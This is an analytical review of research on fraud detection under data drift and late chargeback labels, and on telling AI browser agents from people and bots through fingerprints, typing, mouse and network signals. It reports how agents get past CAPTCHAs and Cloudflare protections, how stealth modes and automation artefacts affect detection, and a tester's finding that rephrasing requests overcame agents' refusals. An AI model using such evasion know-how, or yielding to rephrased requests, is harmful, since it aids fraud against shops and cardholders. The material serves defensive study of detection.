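This 2026 paper simulated drift in mental-health data until a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. A monitor that tracked precision raised one several steps late when labels took a week to arrive, and none when they took a month. The simulation lasted only about 33 days, so labels delayed by a month had almost no time to affect the monitor. But a burst of fraud through a new agent could also end within a month.

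*When Does Oversampling Help?*, the largest of these experiments, tested 15 classifiers on six synthetic data streams and six real ones, including 284,807 card transactions. Oversampling means repeating the rare frauds in the training data, or generating artificial ones like them, so that the model trains on more of them. The paper scored each classifier by the geometric mean of recall and specificity, which is low if either is low.

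Longer delays made the first predictions worse on the synthetic streams, which each contained one change halfway through. Results on the real streams varied. When the delay reached 1% of the stream, several classifiers lost more than half their score on the forest cover data but almost nothing on the insect data. A drift detector had raised 74 alarms on the insect data, so the number of alarms was a poor guide to how much late labels would lower scores.

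Delay also made almost no difference on the card data, but the delays tested were far shorter than the weeks or months a chargeback takes. The longest was about 2,850 transactions, which Worldline's system would process in roughly twenty minutes.

The study also let classifiers use newly arrived labels to revise predictions whose own labels were still pending. On the synthetic streams, this recovered most of the loss. A shop could use it for boots that are still in the warehouse, but not for a concert ticket that it has already emailed to the buyer. Oversampling added a detectable further benefit in only one of nine comparisons on real data. On the card data, the best resampling method scored 0.902, against 0.897 for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier. Oversampling can also do harm after fraud patterns change, because it makes more copies of old fraud. A shop would need some recent confirmed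 cases of fraud through agents before it could produce useful examples of it.

Methods designed for late labels have also brought modest gains. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) report that theirs improved accuracy by 0.59% to 2.29%.

### Windows, alarms and regular retraining

A sliding window is the simplest remedy for drift. The model trains on the most recent sessions, say the last 10,000, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. A shorter window adapts faster but gives less steady estimates. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a window of 10,000 sessions contains 20 frauds. If one in twenty came through an agent, the model would have only one example of agent fraud. A longer window would contain more, but some might involve versions of the agent that no longer exist. A sliding window would also discard older human sessions that are still useful.

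With a drift alarm, the shop doesn't have to discard data on a fixed schedule. The alarm compares recent errors or inputs with earlier ones and triggers retraining when the difference is large enough. Castellani and colleagues tested ADWIN, a common alarm based on errors, and found that it performed well only when they labelled more than 25% of cases and labels arrived less than 200 cases late. With fewer or later labels, the alarm missed the change or went off after the model had already recovered. Carcillo and colleagues estimate that Worldline's investigators can label roughly 0.2% of cases. In Castellani and colleagues' tests, an alarm based on inputs avoided the problem, but the researchers had deliberately changed the inputs. Such an alarm would be much less useful if fraudsters adopted the same agents as honest customers.

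Drift detectors can also raise false alarms. Prati and de Faria changed only the fraction of cases in the rarer class, as happens when fraud becomes more or less common, and kept the classifier's behaviour within each class the same. When the classifier made more errors on one class than on the other, this change raised the chance of a false alarm from a common error-based detector by up to 70 percentage points. Their own monitor, which tracks recall and specificity separately, avoided this. But on electricity and flight data in their original order, even this kind of monitor raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs where the researchers had added no change, because the data were already drifting for other reasons. A shop's traffic also changes with sales, seasons and advertising, so an alarm would be weak evidence that agents had caused a problem.

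Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) doubt that drift detectors are worth using. In *The Window Dilemma*, they compared methods on 11 real data streams and found that ordinary models retrained on batches of data often did better than models with drift detectors. On electricity data, adding a detector raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 76.3% to 82.4%, but repeating the last label scored 84.8%. Some of the benefit credited to detectors may therefore come from using fresh data, whether or not the detector has found a real change.

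Regular retraining seems the better default for a shop that gets labels quickly. But Gower-Winter and colleagues gave every model the correct label immediately after its prediction. No shop can do that, and even nightly retraining can't make up for chargebacks that arrive late.

### Audits that let risky orders through

Random audits of risky orders correct a shop's estimate of recall well when labels are prompt, but less well when labels are late. On card transactions with delayed labels, Prati and de Faria's method for filling in missing labels only partly corrected the estimate of recall.

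An audit of agents' orders also depends on customers noticing and disputing bad purchases, because the shop counts undisputed orders as honest. A customer whose agent makes dozens of small payments may not check each one on her card statement, and the audit would then underestimate fraud in the traffic that the shop wants to understand.

### Fraudsters in recorded data

A thief with a stolen card can change only some of what a detector measures. The Belgian data included the cardholder's age, gender and bank, the amount, the type and country of the shop, and whether the buyer entered a PIN or paid contactless. The thief can't change the cardholder's age or bank without using a different card. But the thief chooses the shop and the amount, and can avoid the PIN by making only contactless payments. A thief who buys online through an agent also chooses the agent, which determines much of the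 browser fingerprint and mouse movement.

Recorded transactions can't show how fraudsters would use this freedom against a new detector. The thieves in a card dataset had adapted, if at all, to the detector the bank used at the time, and their purchases stay the same when researchers test another detector on those records. A detector that relied heavily on the amount could do very well in such a test and then fail once thieves noticed that smaller orders got through. This limits all the card experiments above, including those from 2026.

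Artificial changes to the inputs are a partial substitute. Prati and de Faria took the inputs that mattered most to a classifier and shuffled their values among cases. With labels available, their monitor detected this in 90% to 98% of runs on data about electricity, flights and network attacks. Shuffling is a poor model of a thief's behaviour because it assigns values at random, which makes some frauds look more suspicious than before, while a thief would pick values that avoid detection. Shuffling is a better model of how honest agents affect behavioural signals, because once an agent moves the mouse, the mouse's path no longer reveals much about the customer.

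Tax and colleagues list adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered, among the possible answers to drift. None of the card or stream experiments above trained a fraud detector for this, so they don't show how much it would help. In the earlier test on Brazilian review spam, a classifier built to expect gaming did have an advantage, but that result may not apply to card fraud, which, unlike posting a fake review, requires a working card and an address where the goods can arrive.

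A robust detector would have to rely less on data that an attacker can easily change. An attacker using a ready-made agent can easily change much of the device and activity data, which Stripe estimates to be its most valuable category. The shop would be left with signals such as payment history and delivery address, and would probably catch less of the fraud committed by people who don't use agents. It could limit this loss by keeping a separate model for human sessions, if it could identify them.

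### From human customers to agents

The results about labels should also apply to agents. A monitor that depends on chargebacks has to wait for them whether a person or an agent placed the order, and investigators can check only a tiny share of transactions. Agents would probably tighten both constraints, since a customer may take longer to notice a purchase she didn't make herself.

The measured gains are weaker evidence about agent traffic, because the honest customers in the card data were all people. Their habits changed, and the fraudsters may have changed their methods, but a detector could still learn from one Saturday's shoppers because the next Saturday's shoppers behaved similarly. A detector has no such history for a new agent's first orders.

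The changes in the Belgian data were also temporary. When the Easter holidays ended, cardholders returned to their working-day pattern, and a model trained in March became useful again. But customers who let agents shop for them may never go back to shopping themselves.

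## Controlled tests of telling agents from people

A detector trained on people and scripts must classify an AI agent as one or the other. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, July 2026) tested which label agents get. It is the most direct test so far of a human-or-bot detector on agent traffic.

### A detector with two labels

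The researchers trained four classifiers on 5,000 sessions by people and bots. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. About a third of the artificial bot sessions had no mouse or keyboard activity, another third had mechanical movements and clicks, and the rest imitated people fairly well.

The researchers then ran the classifiers on 1,025 real agent sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser from a program. Claude carried out ten tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

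| Classifier | Agents classified as human | Agents classified as bots | Average bot probability for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (MLP) | 39.1% | 60.9% | 0.63 |
| SAINT, a transformer for tables of data | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

The agents that passed may not have behaved like people. Choudhary and colleagues point out that a classifier tends to be unsure about inputs that fall between the two groups it was trained on, and it classifies some of these as human.

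The earlier worked example assumed a detector would flag 60% of honest agents. These four detectors flagged between 61% and 100%, so that assumption was, if anything, too low. XGBoost has the best score in the table, but it would do the most damage at a shop that declines every bot. In the worked example, it would flag all 49,900 honest agents, and precision would fall to about 3%.

Choudhary and colleagues then added a third label, "agent", and included agent sessions in the training data. The agent class had an F1 score of 1.000 in all 30 runs, which covered three types of classifier. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and here it measures how well a classifier finds agents, not fraud. A score of 1.000 means the classifier found every agent and didn't mistake any person or bot for one.

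The paper attributes the improvement to the third label and calls the original problem "architectural". This claim seems too strong, because the training data also changed. The three-label classifiers were trained on about 700 agent sessions, and the two-label ones on none. The paper notes that a two-label detector would classify agents as bots if its training data labelled them that way, so the classifiers may mainly have needed examples of agents. The third label is still useful to a shop that wants to accept orders from agents but not from bots.

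The perfect score is also based on fewer sessions than it seems. Choudhary and colleagues report no missed agents in 22,990 predictions, but that total counts every session ten times and includes sessions the classifiers had trained on. Each run tested the classifiers on only about 154 agent sessions they had not trained on. Even with no errors in 154 sessions, the true detection rate could be as low as 97.6%.

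The three-label version of SAINT misclassified human sessions slightly more often than agent sessions. It got about 1.5% of human sessions wrong, labelling all of them as bots. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 14,000 of the 948,100 honest human sessions at the shop in the worked example. The bots in the test were artificial, though, and real ones might be easier or harder to separate from people.

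### Puzzle games and web forms

The people in the Munich data were playing short mouse games, not browsing. The demo page for the *CapyCap Mouse Movement Dataset* lists the games as sheep herding, thread the needle and polygon stacking. The people didn't type, scroll or open a second page, but the agents did all three. A classifier could therefore have scored well just by labelling any user who typed as an agent.

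Choudhary and colleagues checked for this by removing every feature that depended on typing, scrolling or the pauses between actions. The F1 score for agents was still 1.000 with the nine remaining features, most of which were about mouse movement and clicks, so typing and scrolling can't explain the result.

The games may still explain part of it, because one of the nine features is the number of mouse-movement events per second. Somebody herding sheep with a cursor moves it constantly, but somebody reading an article or typing an address may not touch the mouse for a minute, and would look more like an agent on this measure. The researchers needed only this feature and one other, the variation in how long the visitor held down the mouse button, to detect every agent. That variation probably depends less on the task, because Playwright's clicks lasted under two milliseconds and a human click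 lasts around a hundred.

This check covered only the three-label classifiers. For the figures in the table, "human" meant someone playing a mouse game, so a detector trained on a shop's own customers might pass more agents or fewer. The figures ranged from 0% to 39.1% on identical sessions, so a shop can't predict how its existing detector will treat agents without testing it.

### The same tasks for students and agents

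Wang and colleagues' FP-Agent study, which supplied the fingerprints described earlier, avoided this mismatch by giving people and agents the same three tasks. Both groups used a test website to book a flight, shop, and read and answer a forum thread. Fifty-six undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers and produced 546 usable recordings. Each of the seven agents completed 1,000 sessions.

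Wang and colleagues then trained an XGBoost classifier to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. The average F1 score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1.000 with both.

When the classifier used fingerprints, most of its errors came from Atlas, Claude and Browser Use, the three agents whose fingerprints matched. It never confused a student with an agent from fingerprints, but the students and agents used different computers. An agent running in a customer's own browser would usually have the same fingerprint as the customer.

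Behaviour worked better because the agents entered text in ways that no student did.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Comet, ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it | – | – |
| Claude | Set the field's value directly, or typed when told to | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
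| Skyvern | Inserted most of a long text, then typed the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Students | Mostly typed | Much longer and more variable | Longer and more variable |

The students also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one, which the agents did only for shortcuts. ChatGPT Agent could be identified because it pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

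Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students pressed delete or backspace, so the frequency of corrections did little to distinguish these agents from people. Skyvern would type an answer, delete all of it and type another with the same meaning, possibly because its model had generated several versions.

Students scrolled continuously, while agents scrolled in jumps whose pattern seemed to depend on how the agent reads a page. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to an element in no measurable time, which suggests that they had located it from the page's code. Agents that work from screenshots tended to scroll part of the way, stop to examine the new view, and scroll again. On average, ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students, so a shop can't treat long scrolling as a sign of a person.

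Mouse movement distinguished students from agents most clearly. A student's pointer left a trail of positions on the way to a button, while an agent's produced a single movement event at the button, followed immediately by the click. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) similarly found that agents left distinctive input patterns in online surveys and that the absence of some expected events could reveal them.

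### New tasks and short visits

The scores fell when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task kept for testing | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Some decline was inevitable because a flight form has date pickers and menus that a forum lacks. But every shop's checkout is a new task for a detector trained elsewhere, so the middle column is a better guide than 0.999 to how well a detector would perform there using behaviour alone.

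The right-hand column probably overstates how well the classifier would work on new customers. The same computers, including each student's own laptop, appear in both training and testing, so the classifier could recognise a machine it had already seen, which it could not do with a new customer's computer.

The score from behaviour kept rising for about three minutes, but the agents typically finished a task within that time. An agent would therefore often have placed its order before the shop had enough behaviour to be sure. Adding the fingerprint cut the wait to about one minute.

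A test with 56 students also cannot establish how often a detector would wrongly flag people. The combined classifier correctly identified all of the roughly 109 human sessions in the test set. By a standard rule of thumb, no errors in n independent cases means that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 2.8%. At that rate, the shop in the worked example would wrongly flag roughly 26,000 honest human sessions. The true rate could be even higher, because each student contributed several sessions and all the students were undergraduates at one university.

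### One agent in seven

Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free bot protection on their website, with both of its AI bot controls turned on. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it by name. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but not the browsers that were carrying out the tasks on the test machines.

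Wang and colleagues compare this with their own classifier, which identified all seven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained their classifier on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven and did not test Cloudflare's paid products. Still, the comparison suggests that a small shop on the free plan will get visits from many agents without knowing it.

### Which defences agents get past

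Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested a wider range of defences in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). They built ten honeysites, websites that exist only to record their visitors. One had no protection, and each of the others had a different defence or combination of defences. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, they sent six agents to the sites. They told five to fill in a three-field form and submit a post. The sixth, Crawl4AI, is mainly a tool for collecting web pages, so they asked it only to fetch an identifier displayed on the page.

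All six agents got past the simplest defences, which were a file with instructions for bots to stay away and a filter on the browser's reported name. All six also got past Anubis, which makes the visitor's browser solve a computational problem before the page loads. Anubis stopped simple download tools, but an agent that runs a full browser can do the calculation as easily as a customer's laptop.

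The other defences had mixed results. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile check the browser in the background, while the Prosopo CAPTCHA requires the visitor to complete a challenge. The last column combines Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode with its block on AI bots.

| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
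| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Skyvern | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, ordinary modes | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, stealth mode | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI, ordinary mode | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
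| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" mode | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Passed |

"Blocked" in this table doesn't always mean that the website detected an agent. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to attempt the Prosopo challenge, citing its safety guidelines, and Fayolle and colleagues counted each refusal as a block. Browser Use sometimes found the right button but failed to click it. Turnstile never rejected ChatGPT Agent, but left it waiting on the verification page until the agent gave up. A fraudster could avoid some of these failures by choosing an agent that doesn't refuse or that clicks more reliably.

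"Passed" results also need careful interpretation. The local agents connected from university addresses, which have a good reputation, and Bot Fight Mode mainly blocked traffic from known data centres. It even let through cURL, a download tool that is identified by name in its requests. The last column would probably contain more blocks if the researchers had run everything from rented servers.

### Why concealment often backfired

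Two of the agents advertise modes meant to hide automation, but these modes often made them easier to spot. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported an old browser version in its requests, while a script on the page could still read the true one. It also falsely reported arriving from another website and gave its notification permission as "default", a value browsers don't use for that setting. Each change hid one property but contradicted another, and an ordinary customer's browser has no such contradictions.

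Browser Use's ordinary cloud mode connected through home broadband addresses, and a reputation service flagged only 2% of them as belonging to data centres. In stealth mode, the service flagged 98% of the addresses. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether the company had intended this. The two modes' browser fingerprints were almost indistinguishable, so the addresses probably account for most of the extra blocks in stealth mode.

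The results for Crawl4AI were mixed. Its stealth mode failed two checks that the ordinary mode had passed, but got through Cloudflare's bot blocking, which had stopped the ordinary mode. The "undetected" mode even passed a site that combined Turnstile with Cloudflare's other protections. The finding therefore applies to particular products in early 2026, and their developers can read the paper and fix the contradictions.

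Fayolle and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify each tool. A random forest achieved an average F1 score of 0.54 using IP addresses, 0.42 using the way the browser opened an encrypted connection, 0.93 using browser fingerprints and 0.99 using all three. Agents in data centres were the easiest to identify. Agents on a local machine often used the same Chrome as a person, so they opened encrypted connections in exactly the same way.

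The human data in this test came from only 40 visits, made by the researchers on two of their own Linux computers, so each test set would have contained about eight human visits. The study is good evidence that these agents differ from one another, but almost no evidence of how many real customers the classifier would mistake for agents.

### Six agents on seven unusual pages

Kang and colleagues' attribution study dates from June 2026, and they have since updated it with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent six agents 30 times each through seven pages designed to bring out differences, and asked 30 people to do the same. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. On another, the site waited between 1.5 and 3 seconds before confirming a click.

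Kang and colleagues' classifier identified every agent and every person correctly from behaviour alone. It still did so after they removed features that might identify the computer or browser. Accuracy was 86% using the timing of requests, 82% using the headers that browsers send with each request and 77% using the encrypted connection, although these three figures also include three traditional web crawlers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical network data, and the classifier identified no Gemini sessions from that data alone.

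But the design of the pages may have made it easier to tell agents from people. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, perhaps because they planned the whole visit in advance and dropped the final step. The people were told to complete all seven pages. Since the behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened, the classifier could have separated those four agents from people by the missing page alone. An online shop could not rely on a skipped page in this way, because many honest customers leave without looking at everything.

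The network results for people have a simpler weakness. To protect the participants' privacy, the researchers had all 30 use a laptop belonging to the team, so the F1 score of 0.97 for recognising people by their encrypted connections measures how well the method recognised that laptop.

The study also complicates Wang and colleagues' finding about the mouse. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer more than 150 pixels on the first pages, and Kang and colleagues describe it as moving from one click to the next, although the total distance doesn't show whether it moved smoothly or jumped. The Claude and ChatGPT agents in the two studies were different products or versions, so a detector that relied on the pointer staying still between clicks might work for one and fail for the other.

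### Why near-perfect scores may not last

Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to have a distinctive rhythm, pausing while the language model generates the next steps and then acting in a quick burst. They designed four features to capture this pattern, but removing all four did not cause the classifier to miss any agents.

The researchers also tried to disguise the agent, first with curved mouse paths, then with paths from a model trained on human movement, and finally with recordings of real people's movements and timing. The classifier still detected every session, including all 524 with recorded human movements. Playwright was still issuing the clicks, without the stream of pointer events that a physical mouse sends. The classifier was therefore detecting an automation artefact, a trace left by the tool that drives the browser rather than by the model that makes the decisions.

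The typing differences in FP-Agent have a similar origin. Skyvern's code makes it type only the last 20 characters of a long text. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the website recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10, probably because the browser processed the keystrokes in bunches. In the forum task, the instructions required every agent to type rather than paste. Claude switched in response from setting the field's value to pressing keys, so one sentence from a user was enough to change a signal the classifier relied on.

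Browser Use, Skyvern and many other agents control Chrome through the same underlying channel, so while an artefact lasts, a shop might use it to detect many products, including some it has never encountered. Choudhary and colleagues expect their result to extend to other tools that use this channel, but they tested only Playwright. They also expect their detector to miss agents that send clicks through the operating system, as some already do.

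Developers can change the software that produces the artefact, and frequent declines would give them a reason to. A single update could then remove the artefact from both honest and fraudulent sessions. A signal that came from the model's decisions might survive such an update. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), discussed in a later section, reports that a web page can identify the model behind an agent from its actions.

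Kang and colleagues argue that imitation would be expensive. They rate the encrypted connection as the most costly thing to fake, because an attacker would have to modify the browser's networking code. They rate human behaviour as fairly costly to fake. They did not test either claim. The claim about the connection seems wrong for an agent that runs in ordinary Chrome, because it already has a genuine Chrome connection, as Fayolle and colleagues' results show. The claim about behaviour is more plausible, but a fraudster can spread the cost of the software over many orders, as in the earlier forging-cost example.

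The high scores also depend on testing with familiar agents. FP-Agent, the honeysite study and the attribution study each trained and tested their classifiers on the same products, and none held out a whole product to test how the classifiers handle a new one. The closest test is the first Munich experiment, which trained four classifiers on people and bots but not on agents. Three of the four classified about a third of the agents as human. A new agent might be easier to catch than those if it uses Playwright, or harder if it clicks in a new way.

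Shops needn't wait for labels when detecting agents, as they must when detecting fraud. A shop can subscribe to a new agent, send it through its own checkout a few hundred times and have correctly labelled sessions the same day. Repeating this after each major release would deal with much of the drift caused by changes in commercial agents. ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests, which makes this easier.

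Recordings of commercial agents won't cover an agent that a fraudster has modified or built from scratch. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in November that an agent built to avoid detection passed most checks, although the intervals between its actions still differed from people's.

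## What companies report from live traffic

Arkose Labs sells fraud and bot prevention to companies including Meta, Roblox and Expedia. Its first *State of Agentic AI Trust Report* covers visits between July and September 2026 to the login, registration, payment, password-reset and one-time-code pages that Arkose protects. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) gives the report's main figures and includes written answers from Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk.

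The researchers in the controlled tests knew what each session was because they sent the agents themselves, whereas Arkose had to infer it from the traffic.

### What each percentage counts

| Figure | Out of | What Arkose counted |
|---|---|---|
| 65.2% | Arkose's customers | Those that had seen agents on protected pages by 30 September |
| 77.4% | Sessions by named agent products | Those it judged legitimate |
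| 7.9% | Sessions by all other known automation | Those it judged legitimate |
| 97.7% | Agent sessions it judged legitimate | Those without a verified signature |
| 70.5% | All registration sessions | Attempts to open fake accounts |
| 17.7% | All checkouts | Card testing or payment fraud |

Gosschalk told Hinton that the fraud figures for registrations and checkouts, including the 70.5%, cover all traffic on those pages, so they do not show how much fraud agents caused. The 70.5% is easy to misread because *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) mentions it in the same sentence as the pages that agents use. The traffic volumes support Gosschalk's explanation, because named agents made about one in 5,200 protected sessions. Even if all of those sessions were registrations, and registrations were only a twentieth of the traffic, agents would account for less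 than 0.4% of registrations.

A verified signature is a cryptographic proof, attached to a request, of which company operates the agent. The 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions without one came mostly from agents that sign few or none of their sessions. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent to sign at scale, and it signed 78.4% of its sessions. If it produced nearly all of the signatures, it made only about 3% of the legitimate agent sessions, and signing all of its sessions would have lowered the unsigned share from 97.7% to about 97%.

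Agents were also much rarer than in the earlier worked example, which assumed about 50,000 agent sessions in a million. At Arkose's rate there would be about 190. A detector that wrongly flagged all 190 would lower the shop's precision only from 15.3% to about 15.0%. Agent traffic would have to grow about 260-fold to match the example. For most shops, agents probably lowered overall precision only slightly in the third quarter of 2026, although a failed checkout would still have mattered to the customer whose agent was making the purchase.

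The true number of agents is probably higher, since Arkose can't count those it mistakes for people. It may also be rising quickly. According to Lagonsin, sessions from Muse, Meta's personal agent, grew more than 30-fold in September, while those from other agents stayed roughly flat. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, so the growth started from almost nothing.

### Who decides that a session is legitimate

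Arkose identifies agents by what they do in a session and by their environment, such as the browser they drive and the timing of the model's reasoning. It then judges whether each session is legitimate. Arkose makes both judgements and also sells the detector, so the detector's errors carry over into the statistics. A fraudulent session that Arkose mistakes for a legitimate one raises the 77.4% share judged legitimate.

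Arkose could avoid this circularity by testing its judgments against outcomes. It could follow the sessions it judged legitimate and report how many later led to a chargeback or a complaint from the account's owner. It could also check a random sample of the sessions it judged illegitimate. The published figures are shares and multiples, without counts or error rates from such checks.

The definition of an agent also affects the result. Arkose counts named products as agents and all other automation as bots, so an agent that a fraudster builds from a language model and open-source code is counted as a bot. Gosschalk concedes that this explains "a meaningful part" of the gap between 77.4% and 7.9%. If homemade agents were as common as commercial ones and were legitimate only as often as other bots, counting them as agents would reduce the 77.4% to about 43%.

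Gosschalk argues more narrowly that commercial agents have the same surface signals as attack bots but mostly aren't attacking. That seems likely, and it agrees with the controlled tests, in which detectors often classified researchers' harmless agents as bots. It is also convenient for Arkose, which sells Agent Trust Manager, a product that classifies agent sessions and lets a business allow, monitor or block them at each step. A business has more reason to buy it if it can't safely block every agent. Meta, which makes Muse, is also an Arkose customer.

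How much traffic a company reports as malicious depends on its labelling rule. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises data for 2025 from HUMAN Security, which also sells bot detection. HUMAN labelled scraping as malicious if the scraper disguised its identity, followed a known attack pattern or otherwise behaved suspiciously. Under a rule like that, an honest shopping agent could count as malicious because it hid what it was. Arkose's figures would count the same agent as legitimate if it seemed to be doing a customer's errand. A shop that compared the two companies' figures might therefore mistake a difference in labelling for a difference in traffic.

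### Muse and Instinct

Two agents in Arkose's data attracted the most attention, and they look suspicious in different ways. Muse runs a browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and presents itself to websites as Chrome. Instinct, an invite-only agent from the San Francisco company Spear Street Technology, operates phones and computers much as a person does. It changes its device fingerprints and connects through home and mobile networks, as attackers also do.

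Arkose Labs rated 24.9% of Muse sessions and 96.8% of Instinct sessions as medium or high risk, but linked no session from either agent to an attack. The headline of its announcement used the Instinct figure. If all the flagged sessions were honest, a shop that blocked them would turn away about a quarter of Muse's users and nearly all of Instinct's. The worked example assumed that a detector would flag 60% of honest agents, which is between these two rates.

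These are risk ratings, though, and Arkose's customers may have let many of the sessions through.

In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk describes his own tests of Muse and Instinct. Muse typed and clicked more like a person, while Instinct left obvious traces of machine timing. But Muse's network traffic was easier to recognise because it came through large infrastructure providers, whereas Instinct's appeared to come from homes. A rule that catches one may therefore miss the other. Gosschalk also warns against blocking Muse by its network addresses, because one of the providers, Fastly, carries a lot of ordinary traffic.

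Muse would cause particular trouble for checks that rely on a familiar device. Suppose a customer has logged in to an airline's site from the same phone for five years and now asks Muse to book a flight. The airline sees an unfamiliar machine, perhaps in another part of the country. Muse fills in the password from a secure store, so the login form records no typing. It can then pay with a single-use card number through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Each of these steps protects the customer's details or saves her trouble, but together they look a lot like an account takeover. The single-use number also prevents the airline from matching the card to her earlier bookings, although Stripe can still recognise her.

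Honest agents commonly show the same signals as attackers. Arkose Labs reports that 69% of adversarial sessions are disguised as Mac sessions. In the FP-Agent tests, ChatGPT Agent's browser reported that it was running on a Mac, while the agent used a keyboard shortcut from other operating systems.

The absence of attacks is hard to interpret without a count of sessions, because nobody can calculate an upper limit on the attack rate. Zero attacks in 300 sessions would be compatible with a true rate of 1%, while zero in 300,000 would be much stronger evidence that attacks are rare. Bad outcomes also had little time to appear. Chargebacks can take months, and when Hinton's article came out on 20 October, the oldest Muse sessions were six weeks old and the newest in the data were less than three.

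Hinton asked Gosschalk how a business could spot a thief who used Muse to pay with a stolen card. Gosschalk replied that the agent often gives no sign of the theft, and that a person paying with the card wouldn't either. He expects account history, mismatched payment details and the pace of orders to expose the fraud. He adds that Muse uses a small set of stable fingerprints, so large-scale abuse would accumulate on them and become visible. But honest use accumulates on the same fingerprints, so a shop would still need to separate the two.

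The products' own safeguards offer some protection. In Gosschalk's tests, Muse refused to fill in a form with an invented identity, but Instinct agreed. Both refused to apply for a credit card but were willing to log in to his bank account and transfer money, with a warning to check the amount. Repeatedly rephrasing a request sometimes overcame a refusal. These are one person's trials, with no success rates, and he has a product to sell. Given these results, though, the developers' rules alone are unlikely to prevent abuse of either agent.

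### Attackers that pose as agents

Attackers may pose as honest AI agents, which may themselves pose as people. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that someone disguised 414,210 visits to one marketplace by impersonating an AI agent. The visits were credential stuffing, which means trying out leaked passwords.

The theory of strategic classification predicts this response wherever a site treats agents more leniently than other automation, and claiming to be an agent takes almost no effort if the site doesn't check. The case shows that a shop shouldn't exempt visitors from fraud checks merely because they call themselves agents. It comes from a single marketplace, so it doesn't show how common the tactic is.

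Impersonation also makes traffic statistics harder to interpret. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* that agent traffic on the network of DataDome, a security company, rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 to nearly 25 billion requests. That figure can't be compared with Arkose's one session in 5,200, because a browser may send dozens of requests to load a single page and Arkose counts only sessions on sensitive pages.

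In one month, most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observed went to product and search pages rather than checkouts (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). More agent traffic could therefore mean that agents are comparing more prices for the same number of orders.

### Stripe's near-zero fraud

Stripe's evidence comes from actual purchases, mostly by agents that call a shop's interface instead of opening its web pages. Sadanani writes that fraud rates have been "near zero" since Stripe launched its agent checkout with retailers including Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture.

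He gives no rate, number of orders or period, and no baseline such as the fraud rate on ordinary orders at the same shops. The number of orders matters because fraud is rare. If the usual rate were 0.2%, a batch of 1,000 agent orders would contain two frauds on average, and about one batch in seven would contain none by chance. Showing with 95% confidence that agents' orders were safer than that would take about 1,500 orders without a single fraud. Stripe may have processed many more, but "near zero" could also describe a sample too small to show a difference.

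The choice of products may also have kept fraud low. Sadanani advises shops to start with a small range of simple goods that go straight to the buyer's home. URBN, which owns Urban Outfitters, began with popular dresses and denim, which probably appeal less than laptops to a thief who wants to resell stolen goods. The fraud rate also doesn't show how many honest orders Stripe or the shops rejected to keep it low.

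Stripe's method of using payment history from its whole network is plausible. Radar can assess an order even when another company authorises the payment, and a new shop can use the network's history immediately instead of spending weeks collecting its own.

But a thief who steals a card with years of undisputed purchases can also use that payment history, at least until the owner or the bank notices. Building such a history from nothing is expensive, but a fraudster may be able to get one for the price of a stolen card. Other details, such as a new email or delivery address, may still reveal the theft.

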